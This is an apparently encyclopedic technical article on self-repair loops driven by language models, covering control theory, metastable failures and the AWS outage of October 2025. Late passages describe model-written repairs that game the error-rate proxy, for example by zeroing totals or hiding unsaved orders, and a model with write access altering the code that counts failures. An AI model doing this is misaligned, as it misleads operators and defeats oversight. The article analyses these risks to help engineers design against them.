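# Self-repair loops driven by language models: how they fail and how to keep them stable

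## What a self-repair loop is and where the language model sits in it

Self-healing software detects, diagnoses and repairs its own faults while it keeps running. It does this through a repair loop, in which a program observes the running system, chooses a repair, applies it and observes the system again. For most of the field's history, the repairer, the component that chooses the repair, followed rules that engineers had written in advance. More recently, researchers and vendors have used large language models as the repairer and given them tools to restart services, alter the memory of a running program or write new source code. Much of the vocabulary for these loops comes from an initiative that IBM began in 2001.

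### Autonomic computing

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's research director, told the US National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the computer industry's main obstacle. A manifesto followed in October, and IBM named its programme autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious attention. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, written for IBM, Ganek and Corbi made the commercial case, citing estimates that companies spent a third to a half of their IT budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40 percent of outages. They attributed these errors to systems that had become too hard to understand under time pressure, not to the operators' training.

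Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), set out the standard version of the idea in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They described systems that manage themselves, given high-level objectives from administrators, and divided self-management into configuration, optimisation, healing and protection. For healing, a diagnosis component would read log files, match its diagnosis against known software patches, install the right one and test again. If no patch existed, it would alert a programmer.

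Their worked example is an accounting system that receives an upgrade of five modules. Minutes after installation, regression tests (which check that software still gives the results it gave before) find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately reverts to its old version. A component then uses the logs and a map of which modules depend on which to infer which module is at fault, and sends a ticket to a software developer, who debugs it. The loop of 2003 could undo a change or install a repair that somebody else had written, but it needed a person to write new code, which a language model can now do.

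Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over authority in stages. Software would first collect information, then suggest actions, and make lower-level decisions itself only as people came to trust it. Ganek and Corbi turned this progression into five levels, from "basic" to "autonomic". The important boundary is between the third level, where the system recommends an action and staff approve it, and the fourth, where the system acts. Progress was slow at first. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a presentation by IBM's director of strategy for the programme, reported that most customers were still at the stage of hand-set parameters and scripts.

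### The loop, step by step

Kephart and Chess described the loop as a manager attached to a managed element, such as a disk, a database or a business service. The manager has four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge, so the model is usually called MAPE-K. The manager reads the element through sensors, such as logs and status queries, and changes it through effectors, such as commands and configuration files.

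Telford gave a simple policy that illustrates the whole loop. The monitor collects details from the system and organises them into situations that need analysis; in this case it watches for an event reporting that an application has stopped. In the analysis step, the manager determines whether anything has to change by retrieving the state of a related service and checking it against the policy's conditions. Planning creates or selects a plan, and this policy has only one, which is to restart the application. Execution sends the restart command. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, which includes the policy itself and a catalogue of known symptoms with their remedies. Monitoring then resumes, and a new reading shows whether the application is running.

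An engineer made every decision in that policy beforehand, whereas a language model can make decisions while the loop runs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined whether language models can achieve the vision of the 2003 paper, and reused its title, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They replaced the separate steps with two modules. The planner, which is the language model, writes the commands for measuring, diagnosing and repairing. The executor, which is ordinary code, runs them and returns the output to the planner, which then decides whether it has reached the goal or should try again.

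The model therefore takes over analysis and planning, and much of monitoring, since it chooses what to measure and interprets the reading. Execution stays conventional. In Telford's loop, a fixed rule decides whether the application has stopped, regardless of what the planner did. In the newer design, the component that chose the repair also evaluates the result, so a wrong diagnosis can go uncorrected through the whole loop.

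### Target, metric, action, disturbance, delay

A few more terms come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback. Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues illustrate them in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems* with three web servers. An administrator wants each server to use no more than 66 percent of its processor capacity, so that two can carry the load if the third fails. The target is 66 percent, the tracked metric is the measured utilisation, and the loop's action is a change to the number of connections a server accepts. A disturbance is something outside the loop, such as a surge of visitors or a backup job, that changes the relation between the action and the metric.

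Delay is the time between an action and its visible effect on the tracked metric. Another of their examples lets one put numbers on it. For an IBM mail and collaboration server they fitted the equation

y(k) = 0.43 y(k−1) + 0.47 u(k−1)

where y(k) is the number of requests in progress at interval k and u is the cap on connected users, both counted from a normal operating point. Suppose an administrator raises the cap by 10 and leaves it there. Requests in progress rise by 4.7 after one interval, 6.7 after two and 7.6 after three, on the way to about 8.2. A loop that measures after one interval sees 57 percent of what its action will eventually do, and may conclude that it should do more.

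Suppose an online shop's checkout service starts failing on some orders after an update to the library that looks up voucher codes. The old version returned a discount of zero for an expired voucher, but the new version returns an empty value. The checkout code tries to subtract that empty value from the price, raises an error and abandons the order. Customers with a valid voucher or no voucher are unaffected. The library update is the disturbance, and it raises the tracked metric, the share of orders that end in an error, from 0.2 percent to 4 percent. The target is at most 0.5 percent.

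The delay in this case depends mostly on how often customers place orders. At night, with fifty orders an hour, a 4 percent failure rate means two failures an hour on average. About one hour in eight would have no failures even without a repair, so a loop that declares success after one such hour will sometimes be wrong.

### Three kinds of repair

A language model can attempt three different things here. One is an operational action, such as restarting a service, adding copies of it, changing a setting or returning to an earlier version. Restarting the checkout doesn't help, because the new process loads the same library. Returning to the old library works, much as it did for the accounting system of 2003, even if the model never identifies the fault. But the shop then loses whatever else the update contained, possibly a security fix, until somebody corrects the code.

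Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of repair in a setting close to the example. They used Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of small services that run on Kubernetes, a system for deploying and scaling software in containers. They gave individual services their own agents, placed a manager agent above them, and ran every agent on GPT-4 Turbo. They then deliberately caused problems by replacing a service's program with a non-functional one, occupying all of the service's processor time, or steadily increasing its traffic. They graded tasks on five levels of autonomy.

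| Level | What the agent has to do | Pass rate, one service's agent | Pass rate, manager agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out a single instruction | 1.0 | not tested |
| 2 | Break a set task into steps and complete it | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 3 | Notice that something is wrong | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Identify the root cause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Remove the problem | 0.25 | 0.42 |

These levels measure ability, whereas IBM's measured how much authority people had handed over. A loop can rank high on either scale and low on the other, and it is dangerous when it has level-three ability and permission to act.

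The pass rates deserve little weight because the model is several generations old and each arrangement faced only nine fault trials. Two details matter more. When the researchers asked an agent to bring processor use below 30 percent of the service's limit, in one run it cut the service's processor allowance, which would have raised the percentage, and the service stopped working. In two of the manager's three trials with a non-functional program, the system restored the service without identifying the root cause, so a successful repair is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. Commercial agents for operations work have since followed, and the products of late 2026 appear below.

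A second kind of repair changes the live state of a crashed process. The model edits values in memory so that this one run can continue, and leaves the program's source code unchanged. When the checkout fails, the discount variable is empty. Setting it to zero lets the order complete at full price, which is correct. Setting the order total to zero would also let the order complete, but the shop would give the goods away. The tracked metric counts only failed orders, so both edits lower it by the same amount. This is a small instance of a problem Kephart and Chess warned about, that self-managing systems would magnify any error people made in specifying goals.

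*LLM as Runtime Error Handler* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents Healer, an early example built for Python programs. When an error occurs that no existing code handles, Healer collects the error message, the program's variables and the faulty source code, and prompts a language model to write a short piece of code to handle the error. It runs that code in an isolated environment, copies the corrected variables back and resumes the program from the point of failure. In the paper's illustration, a program builds a binary number as a string, but the string is empty when the input is 0, and the program crashes when it tries to convert it. The model's code sets the string to "0", and the program continues to the right answer.

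Earlier techniques did similar things with fixed rules, such as supplying a default value whenever a program read invalid memory. A language model can instead choose a value to suit the case. Sun and colleagues tested this on 1,185 pairs of programs and inputs that raised errors. With GPT-4 and no extra training, 72.8 percent of the runs continued, but only 39.6 percent gave the correct result. About a third of all the runs therefore produced a wrong answer instead of crashing, which is probably an improvement for a page of product recommendations but not for a payment.

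Generating the handling code took under four seconds, which a customer at a checkout might tolerate. But the repair lasts for a single run, so every further expired voucher would crash the program again and require another call to the model, which might give a different answer. None of the vendors discussed below advertises this kind of repair. Later work includes HealBench, a benchmark for checking repairs.

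The third kind is a source patch, which the shop releases like any other change to its software. For the checkout, the model would add a line that treats an empty discount as zero. Of the three kinds, only this one removes the fault while keeping the new library. It also has the widest effect, because it applies to every later order until somebody replaces it, including orders that would have gone through without it.

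Patching and live repair can work together. Patching requires locating the bug first, whereas a crash shows where the program failed. Sun and colleagues ran programs that language models had already tried to fix in the source code, and the ones GPT-4 had worked on still raised 109 runtime errors. With Healer, 93 of these runs got past the error and 43 finished with the correct result.

### How far such loops are in use in late 2026

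Some tools only investigate. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described using the company's model, Claude, during incidents. Palcuie rated it superhuman at reading logs and traces, but found that it still struggles to tell causes from correlations and cannot replace human judgment. That weakness might not matter in the checkout example, where the update coincided with the errors and did cause them, but it would matter if there had been three updates that day. In November, Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring software, announced agents that investigate and "act only within set limits". Whether they can also make repairs depends on how wide those limits are.

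Other tools propose a patch. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor*, a September 2026 account by one of its engineers, describes a chain of three agents. The first examines each alert, and if it concludes with medium or high confidence that the incident is real, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. The second rechecks the evidence against the original alert and may approve the plan, rewrite it or pass the matter to a person. The third makes the change, opens a pull request (a proposed code change) and asks the engineer on call to review it. No one normally intervenes before that point. The engineer who wrote the account says the hard part was keeping the agents "from confidently doing the wrong thing".

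Evidence for tools that act alone is thinner and comes largely from sellers. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports a claim by the president of NeuBird that the company's agent can pick up a published vulnerability, find and build a patch, and roll it out in "milliseconds to seconds", under the customer's policies, approvals and gates. A person could not approve a patch that quickly, so either the gates are automatic or the figure excludes time spent waiting for approval. The task is also close to what Kephart and Chess had in mind, since the agent starts from a known problem and looks for a patch to install.

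Surveys give a rough idea of how much authority organisations grant. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56 percent of respondents said they already let some changes reach live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Because the question combines practice with plans, at most 56 percent were already doing this in August. The 19-point fall in one month may reflect who answered as much as any change of policy. *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026), a vendor's press release, reports that 90 percent plan to pursue autonomous IT and 77 percent require human approval. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports that companies do not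 feel ready, and that respondents with technical skills were the most pessimistic.

Human approval therefore still seems to be the usual arrangement, at least for significant changes. None of these headline figures separates restarting a service from releasing new source code, so they cannot show how many organisations let a language model release code unattended.

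## How self-managing systems oscillate, run away or stay stuck

Repair loops failed in three ways long before language models chose the repairs. In oscillation, each correction provokes the next, so the system moves back and forth between states. In runaway adaptation, the corrections push the system further and further from its target. A system can also stay stuck in a bad state after the original cause has gone. These failures can happen even when the diagnosis is right and the repair is well written, because they come from the size and timing of the corrections and from other loops acting on the same system. A more capable repairer therefore does not remove them.

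### On/off control and hysteresis

The simplest loop switches between only two settings. Litoiu, Shaw and colleagues (2017) give the example of a household thermostat in *What Can Control Theory Teach Us About Assurances in Self-Adaptive Software Systems?* The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 23°C and off otherwise. Such a loop oscillates by design, because neither setting holds the room at 23°C.

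Their software counterpart is a web service with a main server and a spare. Suppose a loop starts the spare when average processor use is above 80 percent and stops it when use is below 80 percent, and steady traffic is enough to keep one server 82 percent busy. When the loop starts the spare, use drops to 41 percent on each server, so the loop stops the spare. Use then returns to 82 percent, and the loop starts the spare again. Because each action triggers the next, the cycle repeats for as long as the traffic stays at that level.

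Hysteresis damps this cycle by using one threshold to start acting and another to stop. The gap between them has to be wider than the jump the action causes. Starting the spare at just over 80 percent leaves both servers at just over 40 percent, so a stop threshold of 45 would still produce the cycle. With a stop threshold of 35, the loop keeps the spare on until the total work falls below 70 percent of one server's capacity. The main server then runs at about 70 percent, ten points below the start threshold, which leaves room for ordinary fluctuations. The drawback is that the spare sometimes stays on when one server would be enough.

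An on/off loop also responds to small and huge surges alike by adding a single spare server. Proportional control instead sets the size of the correction by multiplying the error by a factor called the gain. In an example from Litoiu and colleagues, a cluster misses its target for requests handled per unit of time, and the loop starts two servers for every 100 requests of error, so an error of 200 adds four servers. An error below 50 calls for less than one server, so the loop adds none and the error remains. Integral control corrects this remaining error by acting on the error accumulated over time, which eventually grows large enough to add another server. It responds slowly by itself, so engineers usually combine it with proportional control.

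### Four properties of a controller

Control engineers judge a loop by its stability, accuracy, settling time and overshoot. A loop is stable if its corrections bring the tracked metric towards the target and keep it nearby. Its accuracy is measured by the error that remains once the metric has stopped moving, such as the leftover error in the cluster. Settling time is how long the metric takes to come within a chosen tolerance of the target and stay there. Overshoot is how far the metric goes past the target before settling.

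Definitions of stability differ. Litoiu and colleagues call a loop unstable if its overcorrections never decrease. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (Cámara, Weyns and colleagues, 2020) gives an automatically checkable definition for software, under which the error, once small, must stay within a stated tolerance forever. If a thermostat lets the temperature swing by half a degree all winter, it is unstable by the first definition but stable by the second if the tolerance is one degree. The paper defines settling time as the earliest moment after which the error stays within the tolerance, or as infinite if no such moment exists. Anyone specifying a repair loop therefore has to state a tolerance to make clear what "stable" means.

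### Why a late measurement makes a sound correction too strong

Take again the web servers that an administrator wants at 66 percent of capacity. Let e(k) be the error at step k, in percentage points above the target, and suppose each step corrects a fraction g of the error that the loop measures. If the measurement is current,

e(k+1) = e(k) − g·e(k) = (1 − g)·e(k)

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error shrinks toward zero when 1 − g is between −1 and 1, or equivalently when g is between 0 and 2. If g is between 0 and 1, the metric approaches the target from one side. If g is exactly 1, the metric reaches the target in one step. If g is between 1 and 2, the metric overshoots the target at every step, but by less each time.

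A negative g means the loop corrects in the wrong direction, so the error grows at every step and the system never crosses the target. This is the simplest form of runaway adaptation. The GPT-4 agent that cut a service's processor allowance to lower its percentage use made this mistake.

Now let the loop see the error one step late:

e(k+1) = e(k) − g·e(k−1)

We can find out when this error dies away by trying a solution in which every step multiplies the error by the same number z. This gives z² − z + g = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4g))/2. For g between 0 and ¼, both values of z lie between 0 and 1, and the error fades without oscillating. Above ¼, the square root is of a negative number and the error oscillates, with swings that are multiplied by √g at every step. The swings shrink only if g is below 1. The safe range for g has therefore halved, from between 0 and 2 to between 0 and 1.

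Suppose a surge of visitors puts the servers 10 points above target at step 0, after a period with no error.

| Step | g = 1.2, current measurement | g = 1.2, one step late | g = 0.5, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 19.1 | −1.3 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 12.9 | 0 |
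| 8 | 0.00 | −10.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −25.5 | 0.6 |

The late loop in the middle column goes wrong between steps 1 and 3. At step 1 it responds to the original 10-point error by taking off 12 points, which leaves the servers 2 points below target. At step 2 it responds to the error from step 1, which was still 10 points because no correction had yet taken effect, and repeats the 12-point cut. From there the swings grow by about 10 percent a step.

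A gain of 1, which worked perfectly with a current measurement, produces a swing that never fades when the measurement is one step old. Reducing g to 0.5 restores stability, and the loop then overshoots by 2.5 points and settles to within one point in seven steps. A gain of 0.25 also settles in seven steps, without overshooting. Longer delays lower the stability limit further, so g must stay below about 0.62 for a delay of two steps and about 0.28 for five. Cooldowns, which make a loop wait after one action before it takes another, address the same problem by changing the timing and are discussed below with the pacing of releases.

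Real metrics have a ceiling. By step 17 the equation for the late loop would put processor use at 107 percent, which no server can report. Rafiliu, Eles and Peng point out in *Stability of Adaptive Feedback-based Resource Managers for systems with Execution Time Variations* that a manager monitoring utilisation can detect an overload but not measure its size. Meanwhile, work builds up in queues, and the manager may need several corrections to clear it. The paper instead tracks demand, counting the queued jobs, and calls a system stable if the overload stays finite. An error rate has the same weakness as utilisation, since it reads 100 percent whether a service is slightly broken or has a large backlog.

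### Metastable failures

A system can stay overloaded after the original cause is gone. Bronson and colleagues named this "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), after years of operating large systems. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because such problems were already well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

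Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, explain metastable failure with a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90 percent of requests lets the same system serve 3,000. At that load the system is vulnerable, because if the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The cache can refill only from the database's answers, which no longer arrive in time, so the overload continues after the original fault in the cache is gone. Operators routinely accept this vulnerability because the alternative is to pay for a database ten times as large.

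Retries are the most common way such a failure sustains itself. A retry is a small repair loop in which a client that gets no answer sends its request again. This is the right response when a message is lost, but not when the server is slow. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, modelled a server that handles 35 requests per time step, clients that send 30, and a retry for any request still unanswered after four steps. Without a disturbance, the system has spare capacity. A short surge causes a backlog that soon clears, but after a longer surge the backlog grows without limit and useful work collapses, even though clients have gone back to sending 30 new requests per step.

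The overload starts to sustain itself once roughly 140 requests are waiting. A new request then waits four steps for its turn, and the client sends it again before the answer arrives, so thirty new requests create at least sixty pieces of work, against a capacity of 35. The server spends more and more of its time answering copies of requests it has already answered, which delays the remaining originals and causes more copies.

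Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Where the reports gave a duration, the failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Engineers' errors, including faulty code or configuration changes, accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers. The reports varied in detail, and the researchers had to use judgment in classifying them. Organisations also tend to publish reports only on serious incidents. The study therefore shows that metastable failures are widespread and often severe, but it provides little evidence of how frequent they are.

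In over 55 percent of the cases, engineers recovered by shedding load, which means refusing or slowing part of the incoming work. Others restarted servers to empty the queues. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think load shedding treats only the symptom. In their model, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. It also disappears, without the extra waiting, if the server keeps retries in a separate queue and answers original requests first. Limiting the number of retries is not enough. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models, simulators and emulated services to find the conditions that put a system at risk before it fails.

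A metastable failure can make a correct repair look like a failed one. Suppose a faulty update triggers an overload and the loop correctly rolls back to the old version. The error rate stays high because retries now sustain the overload, so the loop may treat the rollback as a failure and try another repair. Each further restart or rollback removes capacity that the system needs to recover.

### Two sound managers, one unsound system

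Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace the retry storm to a circle of components that each behave well alone. The client retries to reduce its list of unanswered requests, and the server answers whatever is in its queue to shorten it, but each component's attempt to recover pushes the other further from recovery. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a circle a metastable fault and prove that, in systems that fit their model, no metastable failure can occur without one. A designer can therefore examine the components in pairs, note which actions can push a neighbour away from its good state, and look for a circle. Whether a fault turns into a failure depends on which actions happen first.

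Their main case is a simple form of self-repair on a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each one was supposed to send the manager a regular signal, called a heartbeat. When a heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the number of active servers began to oscillate, and it kept oscillating even when the crashed servers were available again.

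Servers under heavy load were too busy to send heartbeats, and waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep. Both details had looked harmless. After the crashes, the remaining servers became overloaded and missed heartbeats. The manager immediately put them to sleep, while their replacements were still starting, so even fewer servers carried the load. When the replacements woke, they were overloaded too and missed their own heartbeats. Diagnosing a server that missed heartbeats as dead and replacing it were both reasonable for the crashes that the designers had in mind.

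The remedy keeps the manager's decisions but changes their order. The manager delays each sleep command by more than the time needed to wake a server plus one heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. A 60-second delay would be too short because servers can miss heartbeats at different moments, so a sleep command for one could take effect before a replacement for another was ready. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that the longer delay restores the minimum number of active servers after any temporary wave of crashes. The proof assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active and that commands always arrive, and it applies to a model of the cluster rather than the platform's production system. The proof does not require knowing that busy servers miss heartbeats, which is encouraging because engineers rarely know such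 hidden connections in advance.

Researchers had met the same problem nearly two decades earlier, when they tried to save electricity in data centres. Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, describes a web server with two managers. One slows the processor when the server has little to do. The other, admission control, accepts fewer requests when responses become slow. Each loop is stable by itself. Together, on a quiet server, they go wrong as follows:

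- The first manager slows the processor, and response times rise.
- Admission control reacts by turning requests away.
- The server now has even less to do, so the first manager slows the processor again.

The server ends up nearly idle while it refuses customers. Abdelzaher detects such conflicts by drawing an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects, with a plus sign if the two move together and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. If the signs around a loop multiply to a plus, the loop reinforces a change instead of correcting it. In this server, longer delays reduce admissions (minus), fewer admissions reduce utilisation (plus), lower utilisation reduces processor speed (plus), and lower speed lengthens delays (minus). The product is a plus, so the loop reinforces itself.

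The sign test can miss harmful interactions. In a second case, one manager adjusted processor speed and another switched whole machines on and off, both in response to the same delay. The combined loop passed the sign test, yet the two policies together used more energy. Slower processors probably lengthened the delay, so the second manager switched on more machines, and the first then slowed them all down. Abdelzaher instead used a shared module to choose the number of machines and the processor speed in each of three tiers. It adjusted these six settings in whichever direction reduced total energy while keeping delay within a limit. On a testbed of 17 machines running a standard web-shop benchmark, this performed best of the policies compared. AdaptGuard, a later system that disconnects a loop caught in a harmful cycle, is covered below with other ways to stop such cycles.

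Central coordination needs access to every manager. *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* (Kansal, Liu and colleagues, 2009) notes that many systems do not offer this access, for example when an application runs on somebody else's cloud. It also warns that uncoordinated power controls can cause unsafe behaviour as well as waste. *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs* (Kephart, Chan and colleagues, 2007) describes a small working web system at IBM with separate managers for power and performance, where an administrator defined one function that scored both goals. A shared function at least prevents the managers from pursuing incompatible targets, but somebody has to know that both managers exist. A language model with permission to restart services runs alongside any existing autoscalers, health checks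 and retry rules, and few teams have a complete list of those.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted customers for fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that maintains DNS records for the database service DynamoDB. Programs use these records to find a service's network address. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which addresses to publish. Three independent Enactors apply the plans, so that the system can keep working if one fails.

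That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's regional address with its own outdated plan. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that outdated plan, along with every address in it. This left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so operators had to repair them by hand. As in the late-measuring loop, the slow Enactor acted on outdated information, but here a single such action was enough to cause the failure.

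Engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Disruption continued for almost twelve more hours, and several automatic recovery mechanisms prolonged it.

The first was the system that manages the physical servers on which AWS starts customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and renews it through regular checks that depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the DNS failure. When DynamoDB recovered, the manager tried to re-establish them across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the manager queued new ones. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It is also a metastable failure, because retries sustained the overload after the trigger had gone. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting selected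 hosts, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the manager again held leases on all the servers.

New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network configuration. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, were putting the new machines into service before that configuration arrived. Health checks alternated between failing and passing, even where the underlying equipment was healthy, so nodes were repeatedly removed from DNS and restored. This put extra load on the health-check system, which fell behind, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought all the healthy nodes back and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after virtual machines had recovered.

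Automatic repairs also harmed other services. Failed health checks caused machines behind Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, to be terminated while replacements were still difficult to launch. Redshift, a data warehouse, automatically replaces the machines in a cluster if their credentials expire. Because launches were impaired, the replacements could not finish, and clusters stuck partway through could not answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog of stuck clusters from growing at 6:45 a.m., but the last ones were not restored until 4:05 the next morning.

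AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced throttling based on queue length, a test of the lease manager's recovery, and a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer may remove when failing health checks cause a failover. The capacity limit is the most transferable of these changes because it restricts the harm from wrong health checks, whatever the reason for the error. AWS gives no figures for the capacity that each mechanism removed, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the twelve hours each one caused.

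### What control theory offers where its equations fail

The calculation with g works because one metric, one adjustable quantity and a known delay describe the whole loop. AWS is too complex to describe this way. Litoiu and colleagues accept that control theory applies directly only to quantitative metrics in systems simple enough to model, which excludes many self-adaptive systems. Actions in such systems are often sequences of steps with long lags and uncertain consequences, rather than adjustments to a motor or a valve. Litoiu and colleagues argue that the theory is still useful as a source of design questions, such as how strongly and how quickly a loop should correct. The MAPE-K model specifies the functions a loop must have but doesn't cover these questions.

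Some of the questions concern the metric. Does the loop measure what its owner cares about, or only a proxy? If it's a proxy, how closely does it track what the owner cares about? The checkout's error rate was only a proxy, because giving the goods away also lowered it. Is the target a value to approach from either side, or a limit the metric must never cross? Overshooting a value may be acceptable, but overshooting a limit is not.

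Litoiu and colleagues consider it more important to know whether an action raises or lowers the metric than to know exactly how much. The equations support this, because with an up-to-date measurement the loop converges for any g between 0 and 2 but for no negative g. A designer should also ask whether the available actions are powerful enough to counter the expected disturbances. Early cruise controls operated only the accelerator, so they could speed a car up but not slow it down. A loop that could only restart the faulty checkout would be limited in the same way.

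Goals are worth checking for conflicts before the loop runs. If a designer sets one limit on waiting time and another on energy use, the first may require adding a server just when the second requires removing one. Litoiu and colleagues advise against combining targets this way and suggest a single target, with an explicit function to weigh the remaining goals against each other.

Delay is the hardest to settle, because lags in software vary widely and engineers can seldom put an upper bound on them. Without that bound, they can't calculate the largest safe correction. A cautious engineer would assume a long delay and correct by a small fraction, which makes recovery slower. Even good answers to all these questions do not prove that the system is stable. Where no model exists, Litoiu and colleagues recommend verifying the critical properties piece by piece while the system runs, since checking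 an entire system at run time often takes too many resources.

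## What changes when the repairer can rewrite code

The loops in the previous section chose from a few fixed actions, such as starting a server or sending a request again. A language model that edits source code isn't limited to a fixed set of actions, so it can repair faults that nobody planned for, but most of the assumptions behind the stability calculations no longer hold.

### Why a fixed list of repairs runs out

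In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety. Any controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. In the simplest version, each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. A repair loop with three responses can then produce the outcome its owner wants for at most three faults. If it faces twelve faults, at least nine will end in some other outcome, whichever responses it chooses.

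Real recovery actions do better than this count suggests, because one action can fix many faults. A restart clears most kinds of corrupted memory, and a rollback undoes any fault that an update introduced, including the expired-voucher fault in the checkout. But if an outside supplier runs the voucher service and changes it to return an empty value for expired vouchers, the shop has no update of its own to roll back. Restarts and extra servers don't help either, so orders with expired vouchers fail until somebody writes new code.

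Litoiu and colleagues make a similar point about control in general. Engineers design a system's adjustable settings with some knowledge of the disturbances they expect, and no single controller can handle a very wide range of them.

Language models now write unplanned repairs well enough for this argument to matter in practice. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Each model tried each issue three times, and 657 of the 900 attempts passed the projects' tests. By the benchmark's estimate, 70 of the issues would take an experienced engineer at least 15 minutes to fix. Failure to find the right code accounted for only 17 of the 243 failed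 attempts.

The researchers attribute 16.5 percent of the failures to tests that rejected working patches, and they acknowledge that weak tests can also let wrong patches through. The models also had an advantage, because each attempt began with a person's written description of the problem, while a repair loop usually begins with an alert. Even so, no restart or rollback rule could have resolved the issues the models were given, because they required code that did not exist yet.

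### The old assumptions, applied to the checkout

The calculation with the gain g in the previous section requires an action whose direction is known and whose size the designer can limit. Starting a server lowers the load on the others, and the designer can restrict the loop to one server at a time. With a patch, neither the direction nor the size of the effect is guaranteed. A patch that treats an empty discount as zero lowers the checkout's error rate. A patch that wraps the whole price calculation in an error handler and charges the last computed price also lowers the error rate, but it will charge wrong prices whenever anything else in the calculation fails. A test can confirm that a patch helps the failing order, but it gives little evidence about how the patch affects other orders.

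Models tend to change too many lines, so limiting the number is tempting. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared fixes by three models of the GPT-5 family with human fixes to the same competition programs. The models changed more lines than necessary and sometimes wrote a new solution. In one of the attempts that Jiang and colleagues examined, GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from another library into the documentation tool Sphinx, whereas the human fix temporarily wrapped one existing method.

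Limiting the number of lines in a patch makes it easier to review, but a short patch can still have wide effects. For example, Claude fixed a loss of precision in the astronomy library Astropy with a rule so broad that it also converted true/false values into decimal numbers, which broke a test unrelated to the bug.

Stability calculations also assume that the controlled system keeps its structure. The equation for the mail server described one server in one configuration. It stays roughly valid after a restart, but it may not after the code is rewritten. Suppose the model responds to the empty discount with a patch that queries the voucher service up to three more times. An expired voucher stays expired, so each one now causes four lookups instead of one. Retries like these are the most common way for a metastable failure to sustain itself. Any autoscaler tuned for the old checkout may also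 need retuning.

A feedback loop normally assumes that the controller cannot alter its sensor, as a thermostat cannot alter its thermometer. This assumption fails when a model has write access to the checkout's source, because the model can alter the code that counts failed orders. It can also hide failures without intending to deceive anyone. For example, a patch that catches the error and shows the customer a confirmation page, without saving the order, brings the error rate down to normal. Engineers can restore the assumption by keeping the counting code outside the model's permissions and comparing the error rate with something the checkout doesn't control, such as the number of payments the bank reports. The gaming of tests is a related problem, covered below with release checks.

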